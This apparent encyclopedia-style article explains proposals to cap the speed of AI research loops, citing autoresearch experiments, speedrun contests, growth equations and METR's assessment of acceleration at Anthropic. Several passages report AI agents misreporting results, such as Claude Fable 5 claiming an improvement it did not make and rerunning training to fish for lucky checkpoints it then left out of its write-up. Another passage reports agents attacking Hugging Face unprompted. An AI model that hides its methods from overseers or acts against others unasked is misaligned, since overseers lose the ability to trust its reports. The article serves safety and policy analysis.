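# Limiting the speed of iteration in AI research as a safety measure

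## The two loops of AI research and the proposals to slow them

Limiting the speed of iteration in AI research is a proposed safety measure for companies that build the most capable AI systems. These companies train a model, test it, change something and train again, and they use each finished model to help build the next. Under the proposal, a law or a voluntary commitment would lengthen these rounds or restrict the resources that go into them, so that people have more time to study a new system and correct its faults before a more capable one replaces it. Researchers have discussed the idea since about 2023, and in 2026 it reached the heads of AI companies and the California legislature.

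### The experiment loop and the generation loop

Suppose a researcher expects a model to solve more mathematics problems if it learns from more worked solutions. The researcher, or an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself), writes the code, trains a small model on the new mix of text, tests it and compares its score with an earlier model's. If the score goes up, the researcher tries the change on a larger model; otherwise the researcher drops the idea. This sequence of idea, code, training run, test and decision is one pass through the experiment loop. A pass can take minutes if the researcher only needs to check whether new code makes a model run faster, and weeks if the researcher needs to check whether an idea still works at scale. Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told staff of the AI company Anthropic in a September 2023 talk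 that large experiments could take weeks or months.

The generation loop is longer. After a company finishes a model, its staff use it to help develop the next one. It writes code, runs experiments, sorts training data and grades the new model's answers during training. The new model then takes over these jobs and, if it is better at them, speeds up work on its own successor. One pass takes weeks to months. In 2023 Davidson estimated that retraining a leading model from scratch took about three months. The interval may have shrunk since. In July 2026 Micah Carroll of OpenAI, whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, expected new models every couple of weeks that would significantly raise the stakes of misuse and of misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). This is a loose guide to how long a pass takes, because Carroll did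 not separate one company's models from its rivals' and a new model may be only an update to an old one.

Cycle time is the time from the start of one pass through a loop to the start of the next pass that uses its result. It differs from the number of experiments a company runs. A company with enough chips can run a hundred trials at once, but none can build on the others until they finish. Companies can partly choose their cycle time. Davidson gave the example of a company whose AI systems had found improvements equivalent to a 10,000-fold increase in computing. The company could train for three months and get the full gain, or train for one month, get a gain of about 3,300-fold and start the next round two months sooner. The shorter run is better when improvements arrive that fast.

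Both loops run on computing power. The amount of computing a task uses is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Research compute is the computing power a company uses to develop better models, including experiments, training and running AI agents that do research. Inference means running a finished model, either for customers or inside the company. The two categories overlap because an agent that writes experiment code for its own developer both performs inference and uses research compute. Anyone who wants to cap only one of them has to decide whether the cap covers such agents.

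Models improve through more computing and through algorithmic progress, which means better methods that reach the same capability with less computing. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, Davidson put growth in the computing behind the largest training runs at about fourfold a year, and the gain from better training algorithms at roughly 2.5-fold a year. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts or software that lets a model use tools, added to these gains. A single such improvement could raise performance in some domain by more than a fivefold increase in training computing would, and many needed no large experiments. The figures are three years old, but they explain why people who worry about speed look beyond the supply of chips, since a company with a fixed stock of chips still improves its models each time it goes round the loops.

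Recursive self-improvement is the generation loop with AI doing much of the work. AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes it as a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, and that one builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI could not yet do this but might be able to soon.

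### Pauses, size limits and release limits

A limit on iteration speed lengthens the cycle time of one or both loops while research continues, whereas a full pause stops work on more capable models. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes one way to impose a pause, in which the government would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The group sees this as a stopgap until rules exist that let training resume. It uses "pacing" for the wider aim of moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, states that pacing in his sense does not mean halting model training. A cap on research compute would become a pause if the government set it at zero.

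A ceiling on the size of the largest training run does not limit the speed of research. A company under such a ceiling could still run experiments as fast as its chips allow and shorten its cycle time, while algorithmic progress raises the capability achievable under the ceiling every month. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) find a version of this problem in a California bill that exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations). They think a newly trained model below that threshold can probably outperform the larger models of several months earlier.

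Limits on public release barely affect the loops. If a regulator keeps a new model from customers, its developer can still use the model to build a successor, so the generation loop continues out of public view. A limit on research use would slow the loops but still allow release. Under the California bill, as Lifland and colleagues describe it, a company could sell access to a new model while its own researchers were barred from using it to speed up their work. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage because the public would have access to each model before it began helping to build the next.

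### From a talk in 2023 to bills in 2026

Davidson's 2023 talk considered what would happen once AI could do all the cognitive work of an AI company's researchers. In a toy example from the talk, one AI worker writes a research paper a month, and three papers contain enough good ideas to double the number of workers that the same chips can run. After three months there are two workers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two workers finish in two months and progress accelerates, even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows. Progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. In Epoch's data on image-recognition algorithms, the work needed grew by slightly less than a factor of two per doubling, which would mean progress accelerates. Davidson warned that the data were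 very noisy and might not carry over to other kinds of AI.

Davidson thought the strongest objection was that researchers must wait for experiments, and a million extra minds would not make a training run finish sooner. If so, the experiment loop already has a natural speed limit. Davidson thought AI workers might find ways around it, but that nobody should be confident either way. Davidson considered it a real possibility that software would progress ten times faster than in 2023. This would happen just as models were acquiring their most dangerous abilities and existing methods of controlling them might begin to fail.

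Davidson proposes "AI development speed limits" in Forethought's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025). The note concerns responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies set out what safeguards they will adopt as their models become more capable. Davidson treats AI that triples the pace of a company's software progress, compared with 2020 to 2023, as very dangerous, and wants companies to watch for an earlier sign, three years' worth of progress at the baseline pace in eighteen months. Under the proposal, a company that sees this sign should pause unless it has specified protections in place. One of these is a speed limit, for which the company works out how fast it could safely improve its models under its current procedures and commits to go no faster.

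The Forethought note gives practical reasons for a limit. When progress is faster, a company must repeat its safety tests more often, has less time to discover dangers that nobody thought to test for, and may move too quickly for outside overseers or for employees who want to report a breach. A public limit would also reassure rivals that they need not rush. But Davidson ranked the speed limit below security, alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend) and outside oversight, and he allowed two exceptions. A company could exceed the limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, and it could write a new policy with a higher limit. In a close race, the first exception could apply so often that the limit would have little effect.

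*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, is mainly about competitive pressure. Its signatories, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions needed for a deliberate slowdown across all the leading companies. They asked only for the ability to slow down later, and Mowshowitz, who reprints the letter, credits this restraint for its broad support. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. By one count Mowshowitz relays, the signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, with senior people over-represented.

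Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped write it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the letter played down the danger and left "emerging risks" vague enough for readers to interpret in their own way. The letter is good evidence that many insiders expect a dangerous acceleration, but its vagueness makes it weak evidence that they would accept any particular limit on their own work.

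Amodei went further in the autumn. The September essay gave two reasons for Amodei's change of mind: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei had seen little sense in calls for a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous ones would behave, but now they were capable enough to be worth studying for this purpose. The essay proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. But its five principles for a law included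 speed limits, such as a waiting period before a new model may help to improve its successors.

A week later, on 7 December, California legislators introduced several AI bills. Senator Josh Becker and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), which would cap research compute and impose a waiting period (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Another bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026).

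### Where a limit can act

The AI Futures Project lists many things a rule could target, from the supply of chips to the release of models. Most involve computing power, the models that do research, the researchers, or permission to continue.

Limiting computing power is the most direct way to slow the experiment loop. A company with less computing power can run fewer or smaller experiments and fewer research agents. A government could cap the amount or share of computing power that goes to research, tax it, restrict the supply of chips, or require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to serving customers.

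A rule about which models may do research acts on the generation loop. It can be based on a model's age or on its score on capability tests. The AI Futures Project, for example, suggests that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster progress is, the further a nine-month-old model lags behind a new one, and the more an age rule restrains research. If progress is slow, the rule has little effect, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will speed up progress much have less reason to oppose it.

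A third approach, the least developed, targets the researchers themselves. A government could in principle limit how many people work on making models more capable, but such a rule would have less effect as AI agents took over the work. The government could also weaken the incentive to do the research by requiring companies to publish everything they discover. Each company would then pay the full cost of its discoveries but share the benefit with its competitors.

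One proposal is to require companies to get permission before each new round of research. Outside assessors would estimate the danger of a company's plans, and the company could proceed only while the estimate stayed below a threshold, such as the AI Futures Project's example of a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per month. This would slow research only when it is dangerous, and would reward companies for choosing safer methods. But it depends on judgements that companies will try to influence and that a hostile government could abuse. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project called this its best guess at the ideal system. By December Lifland, one of its members, was pointing readers to a newer post in which the group argued that this was the wrong way to pace research for now.

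Wherever a legislator applies the limit, it may slow progress less than intended, because a company short of computing can pick its experiments more carefully, and a company barred from using its newest model can fall back on the previous one. It is also uncertain whether the time gained would reduce risk. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The AI Futures Project estimates that a fixed cap on the share of computing used for research gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. It considers a month gained later more valuable, because the danger is greater by then and the models can do more of the safety research.

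## How fast experiments produce better models

Most ideas for improving a model fail, and most that work bring only a small gain, so progress depends on running many experiments. The clearest public example is autoresearch, a small program that Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. In autoresearch, an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and measures how well it predicts text it has not seen before. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves, undoes it if not, and then tries another.

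*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy left the agent running for two days, during which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger, though still fairly small, model and cut its training time by 11 per cent. The agent was improving a much smaller model than itself, so this was not recursive self-improvement. But Karpathy expects every leading AI company to use swarms of agents to tune small models and then apply the best ideas to larger ones.

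### What takes the time

The loop starts with an idea, which an agent can propose in seconds. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

Next someone has to write the code, and AI agents have clearly saved time on this step. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. OpenAI says its researchers also use its GPT-5.6 Sol model to debug training systems and run experiments, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

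The training run is harder to shorten. SkyPilot, which makes open-source software for running jobs on many chips, gives timings for autoresearch: the agent takes about 30 seconds to edit the code, five minutes to train, and another 30 seconds to read the result and plan the next experiment. If a person needed an hour for the editing, reading and planning, each cycle would take 65 minutes, about eleven times as long as the agent's six. But even an agent that worked instantly would only cut the cycle from six minutes to five, so any further large speedup has to come from shorter training runs or faster chips. The training run for a leading model, by contrast, can take three months or more.

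Testing a change can take several training runs, because training is partly random. Two runs of the same model with different random starting values will produce slightly different scores, and the difference can be larger than the effect of a useful change. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) describes a contest in which agents had to train a model eight times before they could claim a record. Some tests also require real-world use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss agents that book travel, which may have to make mistakes in real use before they can learn from them. Narayanan thinks the wait for such data limits the speed of AI development. Cotra worries that companies will avoid the wait by training in simulated environments and on their own internal work, so that very capable systems reach the public with little warning.

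Deciding whether to keep or drop a change takes seconds, but a wrong decision can discard a useful idea. In Prime Intellect's contest, weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one bad run. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful technique because of errors in its own code.

Finally, the researcher repeats a promising experiment at larger scale, which can take far more chip time than all the small experiments together. OpenRSI, which is building a set of research tasks for AI agents, allots 18,432 hours of chip time to each run of a task that goes from a model with 550 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to one with 2.5 billion. That is more than 300 times the chip time of Karpathy's two-day search, and both models are tiny compared with those of leading companies.

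### Rounds and parallel experiments

Experiments that run in parallel cannot build on one another's results. The following example shows how much a company can lose by running its experiments in parallel instead of in successive rounds.

Suppose each change has a random effect on a model's score, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the researcher keeps a change only if it helps. The researcher discards the half that lower the score, and the average gain per experiment is about 0.4. Running 100 rounds of one experiment therefore gains about 40. If a rule allows only ten rounds, the researcher can run ten experiments side by side in each round and keep the best change, which gains about 1.5 on average, for a total of about 15. If the researcher runs all 100 experiments in a single round and keeps the best change, the gain is about 2.5.

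The gain would have been only 4 with ten rounds of one experiment each. The rule took away 36 points, and parallel work recovered 11 of them, a little under a third. Recovering the rest would require far larger batches, because the best result in a batch improves slowly as the batch grows (roughly with the square root of the logarithm of its size). The researcher would need more than 10,000 experiments in every round to gain 40 in ten rounds.

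These numbers depend on how often changes help. Half of them do in the illustration, but the share is lower in real searches. Karpathy's agent found 20 useful changes in 700 experiments (about 3 per cent). When Red Hat (2026), a software company, repeated the exercise, its agent kept 29 of 198 changes (15 per cent) and improved the model's score by 2.3 per cent. In the table, the average effect of a change is lowered until the success rate is close to the rates in these two searches.

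| Schedule (illustration) | 50% of changes help | 16% help | 3% help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds of 1 experiment | 40 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 rounds of 10 experiments | 15 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 round of 100 experiments | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 rounds of 1 experiment | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

When success is rare, a batch of ten experiments rarely contains two good changes, so the researcher loses little by keeping only the best one. At a success rate of 3 per cent, ten rounds of ten experiments improve the model almost as much as 100 rounds of one. A limit on rounds would therefore slow progress much less than the basic example suggests, if the company has enough chips to run each batch at once.

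The illustration also assumes that the researcher can keep only one change from each round. If all the helpful changes worked as well together as they do alone, the researcher could keep all of them, and a single round of 100 changes would gain as much as 100 rounds. In practice, one change can alter the effect of another. In Prime Intellect's contest, the model Kimi K3 adopted a new technique and found that two earlier improvements had become useless. Claude Fable 5 found pairs of changes that helped together but did harm separately. The best agents retested failed ideas whenever the code changed, because they might now work. None of this is possible in a single round, because the agent has to see one result before it knows what to retest.

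The researcher in the illustration draws ideas at random, but a real one uses each result to choose the next experiment, which makes additional rounds more valuable. SkyPilot's version of autoresearch shows both effects. SkyPilot gave an agent 16 chips for eight hours, and the agent submitted about 910 experiments, typically in waves of 10 to 13. In one wave it tried six model widths, saw that wider was better, and spent about the next 140 experiments tuning the wider design. An agent with one chip might have tried a single width, seen no gain and moved on.

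SkyPilot reports that the 16 chips took eight hours to reach a score that one chip would have reached in 72. But SkyPilot simulated the one-chip search, and the ninefold speedup matches the ratio of experiments per hour in the two cases, so the result is weak evidence that parallel work loses nothing. The agent with 16 chips still went through roughly 80 rounds, far more than a strict limit would allow.

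The illustration's least realistic assumption is that gains do not run out. In SkyPilot's search, the first 200 experiments produced about three quarters of the total improvement and the last 200 produced almost nothing. If only 15 points of improvement were available in the illustration, ten rounds of ten experiments would find most of them, and a researcher with 100 rounds would find nothing in most of those rounds. A limit on rounds therefore slows a company's progress most when it has just found a new approach that can still be improved in many ways.

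If the random measurement error in each test is as large as the real effects, the real gain in the basic example falls by about 30 per cent under every schedule. The recorded gain is then twice the real one, because the researcher keeps changes that scored well by luck along with changes that work. The evaluation group METR (2026) saw this in six long agent runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make steady progress, but when METR retested their final code, it was no better than the code they had started with.

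### Longer automated searches

METR and Prime Intellect both used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed score as quickly as possible. It suits agents well because the goal is a single number, a training run takes minutes, and human competitors have left a detailed record of their results.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes two agents that did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, working on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. The work used about 14,000 hours of chip time.

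The August study was broader and stricter. Prime Intellect ran 18 models a total of 153 times, gave each run eight chips, and cut off internet access so that the agents could not look up existing solutions. The agents started from code that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82 per cent of the gap, while GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36 per cent. Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps after one day and took almost eight more days to cut about as many steps again.

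Prime Intellect also compared the models after equal numbers of experiments. The ranking barely changed, so the leaders had not won just by running more experiments. Nearly all the models found similar ideas, but the better ones repeated tests with borderline results before deciding, and treated a failure as evidence only against the exact version they had tried. The results are noisy. Two runs of the same model ended about 54 steps apart after a day, though the gap between the best and worst models was several hundred steps.

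No run produced a fundamentally new method. Karpathy similarly said that autoresearch's improvements were real but not ground-breaking research. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post setting out an argument by Tom Cunningham, compares agents to pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They quickly clear the easy fruit, then stall until a new model can reach higher. On this account, a faster experiment loop brings each model to its limit sooner, and further progress must wait for a better model or human ideas.

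METR tried to measure that limit in dollars with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value only below that budget. From interviews with two leading competitors, METR estimated that a 1 per cent improvement in the speedrun takes about 16 hours of human work and costs roughly $2,500. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, enough to pay a person for some 20 hours. The estimate is rough, and METR tested no model newer than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks its agents ran more experiments than they needed to.

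### When small results fail to carry over

A small experiment is useful to a company only if it predicts what will happen in a large one, and sometimes it does. In October 2024 a competitor in the speedrun introduced Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, which cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The developers of Kimi K2 later used Muon to train a model with a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model.

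Other results depend on the conditions of the test. A five-minute run favours changes that help within five minutes. In SkyPilot's search, deeper models did badly because they could not complete enough training steps in the time, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do in a run of several weeks. Even a small difference in the amount of training can reverse a ranking. Three of SkyPilot's 16 chips were faster than the rest and fitted about 9 per cent more steps into the five minutes. One setting that sometimes won on the slower chips consistently lost on the faster ones. In response, the agent began to test ideas on the slower chips and confirm the best on the faster ones. A company therefore has reason to be careful about applying five-minute results to a run that is thousands of times longer.

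The danger varies with the kind of change. METR points out that a company can cheaply check many improvements, such as running a finished model more efficiently or changing the training that follows the main run. If it changes the main training run of a leading model, it may not know whether the change helped until it has spent millions of dollars. Companies reduce the risk by testing at several sizes and extrapolating. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on how well this works, since extrapolation from very small models is already possible in some cases, but small experiments may become less informative as the largest models grow.

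The effect of a speed limit depends on whether results from small experiments carry over to large training runs, which is uncertain. If they carry over reliably, a company can complete hundreds of useful rounds of experiments a week on a few chips, and a rule that slows only large runs will not affect most of them. If they do not, each important idea has to be tested in a long run. A company whose runs take three months can complete only four in sequence each year, and a rule that removed one or two of them would slow it considerably.

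### Finding a new method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that was harder than tuning existing code. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch chose models that had not seen the paper on that technique, gave each 3,000 hours of chip time, and blocked internet access. The agents had to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

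GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared results after similar training times, the figure fell to 15 per cent. The technique also seemed to copy existing methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the model reported one.

Both agents went through many iterations without making progress. When stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote that some of these reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It barely mentioned them in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A person would have had to check all the work, which would have used up some of the time the agents had saved.

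Fable 5 came first in Prime Intellect's speedrun contest but failed Epoch's task, and a shortage of computing power does not explain the difference. Its best speedrun used eight chips for just under nine days, or at most about 1,700 chip-hours, and Epoch allowed it 3,000. Combining known techniques was enough to win the speedrun, where each test took minutes, but Epoch's task required a better idea than the ones already in use.

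Epoch also tested two newer models that had probably seen the paper in training, but neither matched the performance of the original technique. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method based on part of the published technique. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the technique but stopped after several failed experiments.

The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. But a second study found a similar weakness. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results, and the authors rejected both.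 AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. Extra rounds helped little because the agents used them to continue the same unpromising approach.

In the earlier illustration, a researcher whose ideas help 16 per cent of the time gains about 8 points in 100 rounds of one experiment, while one whose ideas help half the time gains about 15 in ten rounds of ten experiments. Both run 100 experiments, but the second gains almost twice as much in a tenth of the rounds. A company could therefore offset much of the effect of a limit on rounds if its people, or its next model, became better at choosing what to try.

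## How each new model speeds up work on the next

Besides choosing experiments better and taking over more tasks, a new model can increase the amount of research a company does. The company can run more copies on the same chips if the model needs less computing for the same work, and each copy gets more done in a day if the model works faster. The company can then put more research effort into the next model, which may arrive sooner and increase that effort further.

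Chan and colleagues focus on software improvements because a company can start using a better model almost immediately, whereas better chips can take years to manufacture. They report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

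These figures show how much work AI does, but not whether the next model will arrive sooner, because ideas for improving models may be getting harder to find at the same time.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues weigh these two effects with an equation that economists often use to study innovation (the sign ^ marks an exponent):

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the company's software, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of computing. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises over time, t. E is the total research effort of people and AI systems. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps, and β (beta) how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the software improves.

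Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional rate of progress:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

Doubling research effort multiplies the growth rate of software quality by 2^λ. The growth rate doubles if λ is 1, but rises by only about 40 per cent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. Each doubling of software quality divides the growth rate by 2^β.

As long as people do all the research, effort grows only as fast as the company's research staff. If effort grows at a constant rate, the rate of progress settles at λ/β times that rate.

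Once AI does all the research, better software also increases research effort. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = k × A, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays the same if r equals 1 and falls if r is below 1. Davidson's 2023 example of AI workers writing research papers follows the same rule, with λ equal to 1.

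### An accelerating case and a fading one

For the accelerating case, Chan and colleagues use estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from past progress in three subfields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double.

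Suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 1, so r is 0.75. Each doubling then takes about 19 per cent longer than the one before.

| Time needed, in months | Accelerating (r ≈ 1.4) | Steady (r = 1) | Fading (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 | 4.5 | 18 |
| All nine doublings | 17 | 40.5 | 89 |

In all three cases the software ends up 512 times as good. In the accelerating case this takes about a year and a half, and by the end the company makes as much progress in about five weeks as it originally made in a year. In the fading case it takes more than seven years.

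The historical data do not rule out either case. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three subfields the 90 per cent interval extends below 0.75. The estimates may be too high, because they come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power, and some of the gains attributed to better software may have depended on that growth. They may also be too low, because they mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run. They also count a more capable model as equivalent to a larger number of weaker ones, although one excellent researcher may solve problems that a thousand mediocre ones cannot.

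Economists have tested such equations mainly on fields that improve by a few per cent a year. With the values in the accelerating case, the equation gives infinite software quality after about 19 months, which is impossible. Even if r is above 1 now, it must fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. The equation is therefore more useful for showing what acceleration depends on than for predicting when a company will reach a given capability.

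The equation also assumes full automation, which no company has reached. When people still do part of the work, doubling the quality of the software less than doubles research effort. With the values that produce acceleration, each doubling of software quality would have to raise effort by at least 65 per cent for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation are still too small for self-sustaining acceleration, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

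### What METR found at Anthropic

The simplest way to measure the feedback is to ask researchers how much AI helps them, but the answers are unreliable. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions poorly.

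For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

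The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many standard tests into a single scale. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

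Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. Data from internal models helped raise an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. Lack of access to such data may explain why outsiders see less acceleration. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, note that Epoch AI's own index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

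METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though it thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared, but METR took no payment for the work.

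The assessment also provides little evidence about work without clear right answers, and Anthropic's models are nearing the top scores on many of the tests. It did not find that AI could improve itself without people. METR reported that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers had seen "signs of life". The acceleration so far therefore comes from people working with AI.

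Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", defined as twice the earlier pace. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

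### Google DeepMind's steadier record

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026, as described in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026) found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

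People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, so the company was far from full automation. That figure does not measure how much time AI saved, because a company could work much faster even if a person spent a few minutes steering every change. The explanation for Argon's score is a judgement, since one model above the trend could be the start of an acceleration or a single good result.

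*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's recent gains. AI systems were helping researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find errors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran on its own. The company had released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks, but the number of releases is a poor measure of progress because each version offered a different balance of speed and depth.

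Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October findings can both be true. In the growth equation, a company needs more and more research effort to keep its pace steady, because ideas become harder to find. AI could supply much of that extra effort, and so be a major factor in the company's gains, without speeding up progress. The company may also have sped up after October, since three of the four Gemini 4 models came out after Argon.

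METR and Google DeepMind may disagree partly because they studied different companies and used different indexes. Anthropic may have accelerated while Google DeepMind did not. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers falls between a steady pace and Anthropic's 1.9, which is consistent with that explanation but also with Anthropic's index exaggerating the change.

### The dispute over recursive self-improvement

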